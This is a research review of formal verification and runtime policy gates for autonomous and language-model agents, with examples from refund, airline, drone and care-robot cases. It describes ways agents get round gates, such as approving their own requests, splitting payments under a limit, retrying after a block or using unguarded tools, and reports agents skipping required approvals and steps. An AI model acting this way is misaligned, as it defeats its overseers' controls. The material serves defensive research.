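Engineers can also check an agent's design before writing the program. Getir Yaman and colleagues do this with tock-CSP, the notation in which they compare SLEEC rules with each other. The engineer draws the design in RoboChart as a set of state machines, diagrams of the agent's states and the events that move it between them. Software translates the diagrams and the rules into tock-CSP processes. FDR, a model checker for CSP, then tests whether the design *refines* each rule, meaning that the rule allows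 every run of the design.

The process for a rule restricts nothing until the trigger occurs. It then reads the measures in the rule's conditions, such as the temperature, and limits what can happen next. For the rule "sound the alarm within 2 seconds", it allows at most two ticks of the clock before the alarm. After the alarm, it waits for the next trigger.

A design usually includes many events that a particular rule does not mention, so the comparison leaves them out. Let E contain the events in the rule and the tick of the clock. The design conforms to the rule if

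for every run *a* of the design, the rule has a run *b* with *a* ↾ E = *b* ↾ E

where *a* ↾ E is what remains of *a* after removing all events outside E. The values of any measures that the rule uses must match too.

This test finds forbidden events and missed deadlines, but it cannot detect that a refund never comes if the rule sets no deadline. Linear temporal logic can, because it can express "eventually", but it would accept a refund however late. If a model gets so stuck that even its clock stops, it also cannot miss any later deadline, so engineers should check separately that the design cannot get stuck.

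*Toolkit for specification, validation and verification* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) includes this check in its example of a care robot. The toolkit runs FDR in the background and lists which rules the design passes and fails. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) presents the whole process as a tutorial.

### The drone and the dressing robot

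The 2025 study applied the method to two designs. The firefighting drone starts its camera when the temperature is above 35 degrees and the wind is not strong. It sounds an alarm if someone is nearby, and flies home if its battery is critical. FDR found a run that breaks the five-minute ban on flying home after an alarm:

1. The wind is light and the temperature is 36 degrees, so the camera starts.
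2. A person is nearby and the battery is not sufficiently charged.
3. The drone sounds its alarm.
4. One second later, the battery becomes critical and the drone flies home.

Without the events that the rule does not mention, the sequence is an alarm, one tick and a flight home, which the rule forbids. In the full evaluation, the experts had already revised this rule while resolving conflicts so that it applied only if the battery was charged, and the design passed.

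The design broke another rule. If the battery is critical, a person is nearby and the temperature is above a set maximum, the drone must sound its alarm instead of flying home. The design always sends it home without checking again for people, so the engineers would have to change the design.

| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules left after the consistency checks | 9 | 16 |
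| Rules that fit the design's capabilities | 2 | 5 |
| Rules the design violated | 1 | 1 |
| Time in FDR | 14 seconds | 863 seconds, for four rules |

The checks covered only seven of the 25 rules. Getir Yaman and colleagues had encouraged the experts to imagine future capabilities, such as spraying water, and a rule about a capability can't be checked against a design that lacks it. These rules will need checking if the engineers add the capabilities later.

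Both designs are small. The dressing part of the robot's design has three main states: idle, dressing and abandoned. The study does not report how many states FDR explored, but there must have been far more, because FDR also tracks the time and the measures. The checking times come from a server with 2 terabytes of memory. They are acceptable for a check that runs before release, but they do not show that the method would work for a much larger design.

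The dressing robot breaks a rule when two activities overlap. If the user falls and agrees to a call for support, the design requires the robot to complete the call within a minute. If the user abandons dressing, a rule gives them two minutes to agree to try again before the robot calls support. FDR found a run in which the user falls, the robot starts the call, and the user then abandons dressing. In that run, the design requires the robot to complete the call before the rule allows it.

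An expert decided that the one-minute limit was too strict and the engineers should relax it. This seems a poor solution. Someone who has fallen and agreed to a call should not have to wait because they also stopped getting dressed. The published rule about falls contains the same limit, so relaxing it in the design could break that rule.

The violation arguably comes from the formal version of the dressing rule. The English rule specifies what to do when dressing stops and does not forbid a call about a fall. The tock-CSP translation forbids that call because it uses one event for both kinds of call and blocks the other events in a rule while the required response is pending. Separate events for the two calls would probably remove the violation and let the robot call for help immediately.

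### When the environment does not match the model

The main objection to these proofs is that the agent's beliefs or the model of its environment may be wrong. Webster and colleagues assumed that the sensors were accurate, that the planner's routes avoided other aircraft, and that the flight control system followed those routes. If the sensor misses a glider, the Executive receives no warning, and the aircraft may hit the glider even though every proof about the Executive's decisions is correct.

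Checking every combination of incoming beliefs avoids assumptions about which situations can occur, but it is often too slow, so engineers exclude combinations they consider impossible. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues illustrate this with a car's cruise control in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (2021). The cruise control agent receives four beliefs: that it is safe to accelerate, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is braking, and that the driver is accelerating. These give 16 combinations, or 12 if engineers assume that nobody presses both pedals at once. The smaller check would miss a bug that crashes the software when a driver does press both.

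Ferrando and colleagues' solution is to use the same assumptions twice. The engineer writes them in a simple language with three kinds of constraint:

- *When*: the agent receives one belief only while another holds.
- *Before*: one belief or action comes earlier than another belief.
- *Cause*: an action by the agent always produces a certain belief.

A compiler turns these constraints into a formal description of the allowed sequences of events. Software uses this description to generate both the environment for the model checker and a runtime monitor. While the agent runs, the monitor receives every belief the agent gains or loses and every action it takes. If the description does not allow the next event, the monitor reports that the environment no longer matches the model.

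During testing, engineers can respond to such a report by correcting the assumption and repeating the proof. Once the agent is in use, a person or a failsafe system has to take over. The monitor adds little work because its processing time per event does not grow with the length of the run. Ferrando and colleagues tried the approach on the cruise control and on a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity.

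For the small refund agent, an engineer might assume that the notice always comes before the parcel. With this *before* constraint, the faulty agent with one plan passes the check, because the checker never tries the order that causes the fault. The first time a parcel arrives without a notice, the monitor reports it. The shop can then have someone handle that customer's refund, and the engineer can remove the assumption and check the agent again.

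The monitor is much less useful if the agent's beliefs are false but plausible. Suppose a warehouse clerk scans the wrong parcel. The agent receives a notice and then the belief `goodsBack`, which is a normal sequence, so it pays for goods that the customer still has. The monitor has access to the same beliefs as the agent, so it cannot detect that one of them is false. That would take independent information, such as the parcel's weight. Missed events cause a similar problem. If the agent fails to recognise an email as a withdrawal and the customer is waiting for a reply before sending the goods, the monitor reports no violation.

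A monitor's report may also come too late. By the time the monitor detects a driver pressing both pedals, the car is already in a situation that the proof does not cover. A refund can wait an hour for review, but a car on a motorway needs a failsafe that works immediately, and engineers have to verify that failsafe too.

Some assumptions remove the cases that most need checking. One of Ferrando and colleagues' example constraints is that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. As a safeguard against drivers who do otherwise, the cruise control accelerates at their request only if it believes that this is safe. With the constraint in place, the checker never tests this safeguard. The monitor would report the first driver who accelerated when it was dangerous, but the car would then be relying on a safeguard that the proof did not cover.

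A monitor can also check directly whether the agent follows the rules. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) proposes enforcing SLEEC rules while a firefighting drone is operating, with a system that lets people add or remove rules. Runtime enforcement could catch violations that the proof missed because an assumption was wrong, provided that the drone's sensors give the monitor the facts it needs.

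## How can rules be enforced on an agent built on a language model?

Engineers can check what a language-model agent does even when they cannot model how it decides. For example, a refund agent can move money only by sending a tool call to the payment service. That call contains an order number and an amount, which an ordinary program can read and compare with a rule.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that agents built on language models need to be checked against rules while they run. An agent may take different steps each time it gets the same task, so there is no single behaviour to verify in advance. Instructions in the prompt make a violation less likely but cannot stop one. Fixed permissions can stop an action, but they usually don't depend on what happened earlier in the run. For example, an agent with permission to pay refunds can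 pay one even before a reviewer has approved it.

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function of the agent's identity, its run so far, the action it proposes and the state of the organisation. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but its main point is hard to dispute, since nobody can enforce a rule that requires prior approval without knowing what happened before the action.

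### From tool call to verdict

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built FORGE, a gate that engineers can add to an existing agent. It handles each tool call as follows:

1. It intercepts the call before it takes effect and finds the message in which the language model requested it.
2. It waits until its record of the session includes everything that led to that message.
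3. It assembles facts about the call, the identity and role of whoever the agent is acting for, and the relevant earlier events.
4. It evaluates the rules on these facts.
5. If any rule denies the call, it blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent. If no rule denies the call and at least one allows it, the call goes through. If no rule applies, the gate uses a default that the organisation has chosen.

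The agent can often use the reason for a refusal to correct itself. In one test, several agents looked for links between drugs and health problems, and each needed a supervisor's approval before reading a US database of drug labels. The agents read it without approval 40 times in 15 trials when no gate enforced this rule, and never when one did. After a refusal, they asked for approval and tried again, and all 15 trials still gave the right answer. Mean running time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds with the gate.

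FORGE records a session as an event graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an edge runs from one event to another if the second may depend on the first. A plain log would be less useful when several agents work at once, because an approval for one agent may appear just before an unrelated payment by another.

FORGE assumes that a message from the language model depends on everything in the model's input, so the graph can contain too many edges. Palumbo and colleagues call this conservative, because extra edges lead to more blocking. This is true of rules that deny a call for depending on something, such as a confidential file. But when a rule requires an approval, an extra edge could wrongly allow a payment by connecting it to an approval for something else. The approval rule should therefore also compare order numbers.

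The principle in the last step, that a denial always beats a permission, is called deny-overrides. It prevents anyone from weakening a prohibition by adding a permission elsewhere. But it also settles conflicts between rules regardless of where the rules come from. If the shop loaded its original fraud hold into the gate, the hold would block large refunds past the legal deadline, so the shop has to resolve that conflict first.

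### A refund rule in Datalog

FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a logic language that computer scientists first developed for querying databases. In a Datalog rule, the symbol `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". Suppose the shop has replaced its 20-day hold with a requirement that a reviewer approve every refund above 500 euros:

```
Allow(c)       :- PayRefund(c, order, amount).
HasApproval(c) :- PayRefund(c, order, amount),
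                  Approval(e, order, limit),
                  amount <= limit, DependsOn(c, e).
Deny(c)        :- PayRefund(c, order, amount),
                  amount > 500, not HasApproval(c).
```

Here *c* is a tool call and *e* an earlier event. In one session, a reviewer approves up to 900 euros for order A17, and the agent then tries to pay two refunds. The gate has these facts:

```
Approval(e4, A17, 900).
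PayRefund(c5, A17, 900).    DependsOn(c5, e4).
PayRefund(c6, B52, 700).    DependsOn(c6, e4).
```

For call `c5`, the order numbers match and 900 is within the limit, so `HasApproval(c5)` follows. The last condition of the `Deny` rule is therefore not met. `Allow(c5)` follows from the first rule, and the shop pays.

Call `c6` also comes after the approval, but `order` must have the same value throughout a rule and there is no approval for B52, so `HasApproval(c6)` does not follow. The amount is above 500 euros, so `Deny(c6)` follows. `Allow(c6)` also follows, but the denial overrides it, and the agent is told that the refund for B52 needs a reviewer's approval.

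Datalog derives every `HasApproval` fact it can before it evaluates the rule that contains `not`, and it treats anything it cannot derive as false. With a finite set of facts, it always finishes and gives the same answer. Missing facts can still cause errors. If the approval record is lost, the gate blocks a legitimate refund, and if the shop forbids refunds after a password reset but the record of the reset is lost, the gate allows a forbidden refund.

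The approval rule also has a loophole. The agent could pay the 700 euros for B52 as two refunds of 350, and the gate would allow both.

### Forbidden actions and missed duties

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyses which rules can be enforced by a monitor that can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a violation. Such a monitor must judge each run on its own, without knowing what will happen later. For example, if a shop's agent handles each customer in a separate run, the monitor could not enforce a rule that similar customers be treated alike, because that rule compares several runs.

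Schneider proved that every rule such a monitor can enforce is a safety property, which means that

for every run that breaks the rule, some finite first part of the run already makes the violation irreparable.

His example is a rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, before and after the program reads its first file, and it blocks any attempt to send in the second. The rule on refunds above 500 euros is also a safety property, because nothing that happens later can undo a payment made without approval.

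The 14-day limit is also a safety property, because once day 14 ends without a payment, nothing the shop does next can undo the missed deadline. But a gate cannot enforce it. Schneider had noted that some safety properties are unenforceable, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) gave exact conditions for enforceability. It distinguishes actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock.

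A monitor can enforce some timing rules but not others. One rule says that nobody may log in for three units of time after a failed login. A monitor can enforce it by blocking logins until it has counted enough clock ticks. Another rule requires a delivery within three units of every request. Suppose the monitor observes a request and then three ticks with no delivery. The rule has not been broken yet, so the monitor does not intervene. A fourth tick then breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot prevent this because it cannot stop time.

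The same is true of the refund agent. A gate can block a payment on day 3, but on day 14 there may be no tool call to block. Stopping the agent would only ensure that the customer is not paid.

Writing a duty as a gate rule can do harm. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated agent that arranges medical evacuation flights and has to evacuate urgent casualties within the hour. The paper's formal rule permits a launch only if someone reported the casualty during the past hour. If the casualty was reported 61 minutes ago, the gate would block the launch. The equivalent rule for the shop would forbid refunds from day 15 onwards.

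Enforcing a duty requires a component that acts when the agent does not. The shop could start a timer when a withdrawal notice arrives. The timer would remind the agent on day 8 and alert an employee on day 10. A transfer may take three days, so the employee would have until day 11 to request it. The timer could also request the payment itself. The duty would then depend on ordinary software, which engineers can model and verify.

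Each option has its own domain assumptions. The timer, for instance, needs information about whether the customer has withdrawn and whether the shop may still wait for the goods.

### Proving a policy for runs of any length

The loophole with two small refunds shows why engineers need to consider sequences of permitted calls. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for agents that run commands on a computer, with rules written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

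Tether keeps a state that changes with every permitted action. The state includes a sensitivity label for each file, a label for what the agent has read, and the agent's privilege level. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the same file, and tries to upload it again. The two upload commands are identical, but the copy has changed the file's label, so the gate allows the first upload and blocks the second.

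An engineer can describe a bad state, such as secret data having reached the agent, and try to prove that the policy excludes it:

for every finite sequence of actions *a*, the state after *a* is not bad.

The proof is by induction. It shows that the starting state is not bad and that no permitted action leads from a good state to a bad one. Denied actions leave the state unchanged. The proof therefore covers runs of any length without checking each run separately.

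Tether deals with files and networks, but the same reasoning would close the refund loophole. For each order, let `paid` be the total refunded so far and `approved` record whether a reviewer has approved the refund. To keep the example short, an approval here has no upper limit. The gate permits a payment of *x* euros only if

`approved` or `paid` + *x* ≤ 500

No sequence of payments and approvals can reach a bad state, in which `paid` is above 500 and `approved` is false. The order starts with `paid` at 0. The gate permits a payment only if the order already has approval, which it keeps afterwards, or if the new total is at most 500. An approval cannot create a bad state either.

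The proof fails if reviewers can also withdraw an approval. In a short counterexample, a reviewer approves a refund, the agent pays 700 euros, and the reviewer then withdraws the approval. The payment was legitimate when the agent made it, so the engineer should change the description of the bad state, not the rule.

Sistla and colleagues proved seven such statements for a policy of 24 rules. They used a language model to write the proofs, which is safe because Lean rejects incorrect proofs. They also proved some facts about every policy in their language. For example, if a policy *requires* another policy, no rule in the first can override a denial from the second. An organisation could put its legal prohibitions in a required policy so that a manager editing the local rules could not relax them by accident.

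The proofs apply to actions as Tether classifies them, which may differ from what a command does. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, observes its requests to the operating system, and infers actions such as "copy" or "upload". If Tether cannot tell whether data moved from one file to another, it assumes that the data did. With this assumption in place, Tether stopped 74 of 1,590 ordinary programming runs (4.7 per cent). In 17 of them, a command such as a text search had only opened a sensitive file along with many others. Another 50 involved unrequested changes to protected files, and Sistla and colleagues consider those denials correct.

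### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees for FORGE and Tether hold only if every relevant action passes through the gate, the facts the gate uses are true, and the rules express what the organisation meant.

The first can fail because of a forgotten tool. If the refund agent can still issue store credit through the voucher tool, a rule about `PayRefund` has no effect on a 900-euro voucher. Kekatos and colleagues found three tools in their own system that could put a record in a forbidden place without triggering the rule against it. They fixed this and added a test that attempts a forbidden placement with every tool that can store a record, and fails unless the gate blocks every attempt. The shop could do the same with every tool that can transfer value. FORGE has a similar limit, since it does not cover direct network connections that bypass the software it instruments.

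The facts can be false even if the gate records every event. In the same study, the agent could use the tool for granting approvals, so it could approve its own request and then carry it out. The researchers changed the gate to record who issued each approval and to ignore those from the agent. The shop's Datalog rule would need two more conditions to do this, `IssuedBy(e, p)` and `Reviewer(p)`. Even a genuine approval may mean little, since reviewers with too many requests and too little time may approve them without looking, as Kaptein and colleagues warn.

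The third assumption can fail, as the approval rule shows, because the rule's author probably meant 500 euros per order, not per payment. The risk is greater if a language model translates the rules from a written policy, since nothing guarantees that the translation is correct. But none of the assumptions is about the model behind the agent, so the proof about the gate does not depend on how well that model reasons.

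### Customer-service tests

A gate that blocked every tool call would satisfy every prohibition but make the agent useless, so researchers also measure how many tasks the agent completes. They often use τ²-bench, the customer-service test on which Yu and colleagues counted policy violations.

In *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), the agent receives a written company policy and a set of tools, and talks to a customer played by another language model. The tasks concern an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. In the telecoms tasks, the customer also has tools, so the agent sometimes has to guide the customer through a step it cannot perform itself.

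A program compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one, and some versions of the scoring also check what the agent told the customer. Researchers usually repeat each task and report pass^*k*, the chance that *k* trials chosen from those they ran all succeeded. If *c* of *n* trials succeeded, then

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. An agent that succeeds in three trials out of four has a pass^1 of 75 per cent and a pass^4 of zero. Pass^4 is the more relevant figure for a company that owes every customer correct treatment.

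Researchers have tested FORGE and two verifiers, PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide, which use a language model to judge the agent's behaviour. The table shows the pass^4 score, in per cent, without and with each system.

| System | Agent's language model | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | Average of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.0 → 67.3 | 71.9 → 74.6 | – |
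| PolicyGuard | GPT 5.4 | 46.0 → 58.0 | 59.6 → 60.5 | 19.3 → 20.2 |
| PolicyGuide | GPT 5.4 | 46.0 → 62.0 | 59.6 → 61.4 | 19.3 → 61.4 |

The first row cannot be compared with the others because the tests used different agents and different simulated customers. The tasks may differ too, since a later release of the benchmark corrected more than 75 airline and retail tasks (*MAD-OPD*, 2026). Telecoms scores vary widely with the set-up. Palumbo and colleagues left telecoms out because the best published score was already above 98 per cent, yet the unguarded GPT 5.4 agent in the PolicyGuide tests succeeded in only 38.4 per cent of single trials.

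Results for individual models differed widely from FORGE's average. With the gate, GPT-5.2's pass^4 on the airline tasks rose from 34 to 62 per cent, but Gemini's fell from 76 to 68. Most of the improvement came from cases where the gate blocked something. For the 33 combinations of airline task and model with at least one denial, pass^1 was 31.1 percentage points higher than without the gate. The agents evidently made good use of the reasons they received. The gate typically took less than a millisecond to decide and raised the cost of running the models by less than 4 per cent.

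### A second language model as verifier

*PolicyGuard* places a language model between the agent and its tools. Before each call that would change something, this verifier reads the conversation, the written policy and a checklist for the tool, and marks each requirement as met or not met. It then allows the call or blocks it with a short message, for instance that the agent still has to offer insurance and ask the customer to confirm.

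The same tool call can be right or wrong depending on what people said before it, which is the argument for having a guard read the conversation. Booking a flight is correct if the customer has confirmed the details and a violation otherwise. A guard that sees only the call must treat both cases alike, so it gets one of them wrong. The researchers found that 29 of the 43 airline requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. When they removed the dialogue from a version of the verifier that had no checklist, the agent failed every trial of the tasks that required it to change something.

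With PolicyGuard, agents using GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all correctly handled the 24 airline tasks that called for a refusal in all four trials. PolicyGuard's verifier blocked 37 to 58 per cent of attempted changes, often because the agent had missed a step it could still complete. ToolGuard, an earlier system of fixed program code, blocked 71 to 79 per cent and made the Claude and Gemini agents less successful than with no guard.

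Some agents still skipped steps with PolicyGuard. In the tasks that required a change, GPT 5.4 made 29.1 per cent of its changes without first doing a required lookup, compared with 33.8 per cent without PolicyGuard. For Claude, the share fell from 14.7 to 4.2 per cent. Conversations in these tasks also grew by about two to four turns, from roughly twenty. Using a smaller model as the verifier for GPT 5.4 cut the cost per trial by about 13 per cent, but reduced pass^4 from 58 to 52 per cent.

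A check before each change comes too late for some procedures. A telecoms policy may require the agent to diagnose a fault before telling the customer to alter a setting, and the agent can break that rule without making a tool call. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) proves that even a perfect verifier can guarantee a correct procedure only if the system consults it before every step where the agent could first go wrong.

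PolicyGuide, the follow-up to PolicyGuard, turns the written policy into a graph of steps. Each time the customer writes, a language model assesses how far each request has progressed and gives the agent its next instruction. The greatest gain was in telecoms, where 54 per cent of the policy's requirements concern the order of steps, compared with less than 5 per cent for the airline and the retailer.

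Kang and colleagues also checked 160 telecoms runs for both the right result and the right procedure. With PolicyGuide, 56.2 per cent of runs had both, compared with 17.5 per cent for the unguarded agent and 13.1 per cent with PolicyGuard. Scoring only the final state would have missed much of this difference.

PolicyGuide is a weaker barrier than one might expect from its scores. It blocks the first unauthorised change after each customer message, but if the agent immediately tries again, the call goes through. If the verifier crashes, the conversation continues without it. PolicyGuide also costs about $0.40 per conversation, while running all the models in an average airline trial with FORGE costs about $0.27. Because it runs when a customer writes, it would not help a customer who is waiting for a refund on day 13 but sends no message.

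The shop should use deterministic rules wherever the facts are already data, such as amounts, dates and approvals. These rules take very little compute, give the same result every time and allow proofs. They work much less well when a fact has to be extracted from ordinary language. *PolicyGuard* criticises an earlier version of FORGE's airline policy for searching messages for keywords. A search for "baggage", for example, would miss "I'm bringing two suitcases". A language model handles such wording better, but it can be wrong, and proofs do not cover its judgement. Sometimes the shop can avoid the problem by collecting the fact through a button, as online traders now have to do for withdrawals.

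### Splitting a clause into aspects

Many clauses need both kinds of judgement. Kekatos and colleagues split a clause into a spatial aspect (where data or actions may go), a temporal aspect (in what order and within what time) and a semantic aspect (the content of a text). A separate monitor checks each aspect.

A monitor returns one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. "Presumably" means that the verdict rests on a heuristic, such as a guess about what a text means. The combined verdict is the worst of the three. Suppose the shop lets its agent send case summaries to an outside fraud investigator, but only without customers' addresses and only after a manager's approval:

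| Aspect | Question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Can the summary reach only approved systems? | Satisfied |
| Temporal | Did a manager approve this transfer in the past 12 hours? | Satisfied |
| Semantic | Is the summary free of addresses? | Presumably violated |

The combined verdict is "presumably violated". The shop can have the gate block such calls or refer them to a person, and the record shows which aspect caused the problem. This is a sensible use of an unreliable text check because a guess never appears as a definite violation.

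The case for a separate spatial monitor is narrower. Whether data can reach a forbidden system may depend on a chain of connections, some of which open during the run. Kekatos and colleagues show that the temporal logic they use cannot express this kind of reachability for networks of every size. Datalog can, because its rules can be recursive, so a gate like FORGE could check such chains without another monitor. The framework of Kekatos and colleagues also has the general limit on duties, because all its clauses concern the past or the present.

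The implementation is still basic. The semantic monitor searches for words from a fixed list, so it can miss paraphrases, as any keyword rule can. Randomly generated tests also revealed that one part of the program looked up approvals by the partner's name and another by the partner's network domain, so the gate refused all 33 legitimate requests of one kind.

After correcting such faults, the researchers simulated 400 evacuation missions with a simple planner that did not know the rules on sharing medical records. Without the gate, the planner completed every mission but broke a rule in 77 per cent of them. With the gate, it broke no rules and completed 85 per cent of the missions. The gate refused at least one call in 308 missions, and in 248 of these the planner found a permitted alternative. In the other 60, no permitted facility was within reach, so the planner could not complete the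 mission without breaking a rule.

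## Can software translate written policies into formal rules reliably?

A gate enforces a badly translated rule as strictly as a correct one. But writing every rule by hand takes a long time, so several research groups have language models write the rules and other software check them for mistakes. How well this works depends partly on the policy, because some policy sentences have no exact formal equivalent.

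### Which requirements can become formal rules

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviews 80 benchmarks that test whether agents behave safely and securely. Forty-nine (61 per cent) state no requirements, so the agent must already know what is safe. Another 19 (24 per cent) state only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only seven (9 per cent) contain requirements that someone could check the agent's actions against, and the other five were unclear. Benchmarks reflect what researchers choose to test, so these shares are weak evidence about the policies that companies write.

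Hong and colleagues then asked which requirements ordinary program code could enforce. They used the τ²-bench airline policy, a policy for an in-car voice assistant, and one for an assistant that works with medical records. They left out sentences that only give information and those that the agent's behaviour cannot satisfy.

| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 |
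| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74 per cent) |

Simple checks are enough for 88 of the 93. Most of these checks compare values in a tool call, for instance to confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Others replace the language model's wording with a fixed confirmation question or reply. The remaining five depend on the order of events or where information flows.

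The requirements that code could not enforce concerned the agent's tone, forbade it to make things up, prescribed the steps of a conversation, or needed common sense. For example, the airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly asks for it". Hong and colleagues suggest replacing this with a more precise rule that blocks the compensation tools until the customer writes the exact word "compensation". A program can enforce that rule, but it would turn away a customer who writes "I'd like something for my trouble". Whether to accept this is a policy decision that a translator should not make alone.

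The 74 per cent is probably too high for many real policies. The airline policy has few rules about the order of a conversation, unlike τ²-bench's telecoms policy. GPT-5.2 wrote part of the medical policy and an automated hazard analysis produced the rest, so it is not a hospital's own policy. Writing the code also requires facts that people must supply. Hong and colleagues left out ten of the 34 enforceable medical requirements because they lacked the expertise to, for example, list the right dosage units for each drug.

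Code is worth using where it can enforce a requirement. An agent based on GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20 per cent of the airline tasks when the policy was only in its prompt. Hand-written checks stopped all these violations, and the share of tasks completed rose from 68 to 70 per cent. For the in-car assistant, the share rose from 59 to 72 per cent.

### From clauses to rules in four passes

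Yu and colleagues, who counted the violations of unguarded agents on τ²-bench, built NOMOS to produce such checks automatically. They work for a company, Corners, which has not released the program, although they have published every rule it enforced. NOMOS translates a policy in four passes:

1. **Parse.** An ordinary program splits the policy into clauses and records the section each one came from.
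2. **Extract.** A language model turns each clause into candidate rules. It chooses a condition from a fixed list and names the tools to block while that condition holds. NOMOS repeats this pass five times and keeps the candidates that a majority of the repetitions produce.
3. **Resolve.** An ordinary program compares each candidate with the tool definitions, and repairs or rejects any that cannot work.
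4. **Materialise.** The program writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from, and reports every repair and rejection.

The translation is only partly automatic. A person has to list the conditions, 34 for the airline, retail and telecoms policies together, and write a program that evaluates each one. The language model then matches policy clauses to these conditions. Restricting the model to the list helps, because in an earlier version it phrased conditions freely and sometimes reversed a rule, so that the rule blocked the permitted case.

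The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of each conversation. The language model turned this clause into a rule that blocks every tool until the customer is authenticated. But the agent can authenticate a customer only with one of two lookup tools, which search by email address or by name and postcode. Because the rule blocked both, every conversation would have got stuck. The third pass found the fault using NOMOS's table of the tools that can satisfy each condition. It removed the two lookup tools from the rule and left the other tools blocked until authentication.

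| Fault in a candidate rule | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to every tool and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Reads an input that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| Waits for something that no tool can bring about | 5 | 0 |
| Demands the customer's confirmation for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 29 (37 per cent) | 7 (13 per cent) |

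After merging the many duplicates from the five repetitions and dropping minority candidates, NOMOS had ten airline rules and five retail rules. Yu and colleagues also tried the translation without the checks, on a separate set of candidates. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not work. A more powerful commercial model made some of the same mistakes, so the checks are still needed with a better translator.

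A rule that passes these checks can still be wrong. NOMOS turned the airline policy's sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the flight-change tool for every basic economy booking. Another clause lets these customers change cabin if they keep their flights. The agent needs the same tool for that, so the rule blocks permitted upgrades. The third pass would not reject the rule, because it names a real tool and a real condition.

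The checks also cover only one rule at a time. Suppose one rule stops the agent from checking the customer's identity until it has opened the order, and another stops it from opening the order until it has checked the customer's identity. Each rule is fine alone, but together they stop the agent from doing either.

### Fewer violations and fewer changes

Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate, hand-written set of 16 airline rules and 11 retail rules. Measuring against the rules the gate enforces would have guaranteed a good result.

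| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that changed something | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Violations | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Violation rate (per cent) | 66.3 | 2.6 | 30.8 | 6.9 |
| Tasks completed (per cent) | 39.2 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 50.2 |

In retail, the agent made nearly as many changes as before and broke far fewer rules, so the gate did not reduce violations by stopping work. Of the 40 remaining violations, 21 involved two clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules. One of these clauses limits where a refund may go, much like the shop's duty to use the customer's original means of payment. A trace matrix would show that such a clause has no matching rule, but the gate does not indicate that a rule is missing.

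The airline result is harder to interpret. The gate refused 226 attempted changes, and the agent made only a third as many changes as before. The violation rate covers only the changes that went through, so it does not count customers who should have had a change and didn't get one.

The number of completed tasks can rise even when useful work is lost, because 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the PolicyGuard tests called for a refusal. An agent that never changed anything could therefore complete up to about 48 per cent of the tasks, which is roughly what the gated agent achieved. When Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B, the gated agent made only 28 changes in 250 runs, yet its completion rate rose from 22.8 to 46.8 per cent. An airline would need separate figures for the tasks that require a change to tell whether customers still get what they are entitled to.

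The rules certainly block some legitimate work. Yu and colleagues applied them to recorded airline runs that had ended successfully, and found at least four permitted cabin upgrades among the calls that would have been blocked. In another case, a customer confirmed a booking, but the first attempt failed because of a data-format error. The gate accepts each confirmation for one attempt only, so it blocked the second, and the agent transferred the customer to a human. Yu and colleagues defend this restriction because an agent might alter the booking between attempts. That risk is real, but the gate could compare the two calls and allow a retry with the same details.

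### A generator and two critics

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translate policies into Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. All three work for Sondera, a company in this market, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

The pipeline begins with an ordinary program that reads the tool definitions and lists the names and data types that rules may use. A language model, the generator, then writes rules from the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and the policy. Cedar's analysis software checks for syntax errors, unknown names, rules that can never apply and rules that contradict each other. A language model also compares the meaning of the rules with the source text. The generator receives the problems found by both checks and tries again.

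Part of the translation happens outside Cedar, which keeps no record of a session. A separate program searches the conversation for words such as "checked", "reviewed" or "none" to determine, for example, whether the user has confirmed an allergy check, and passes the result to Cedar. A mistake in that program can let a prescription through, and Cedar's analysis can't detect the mistake.

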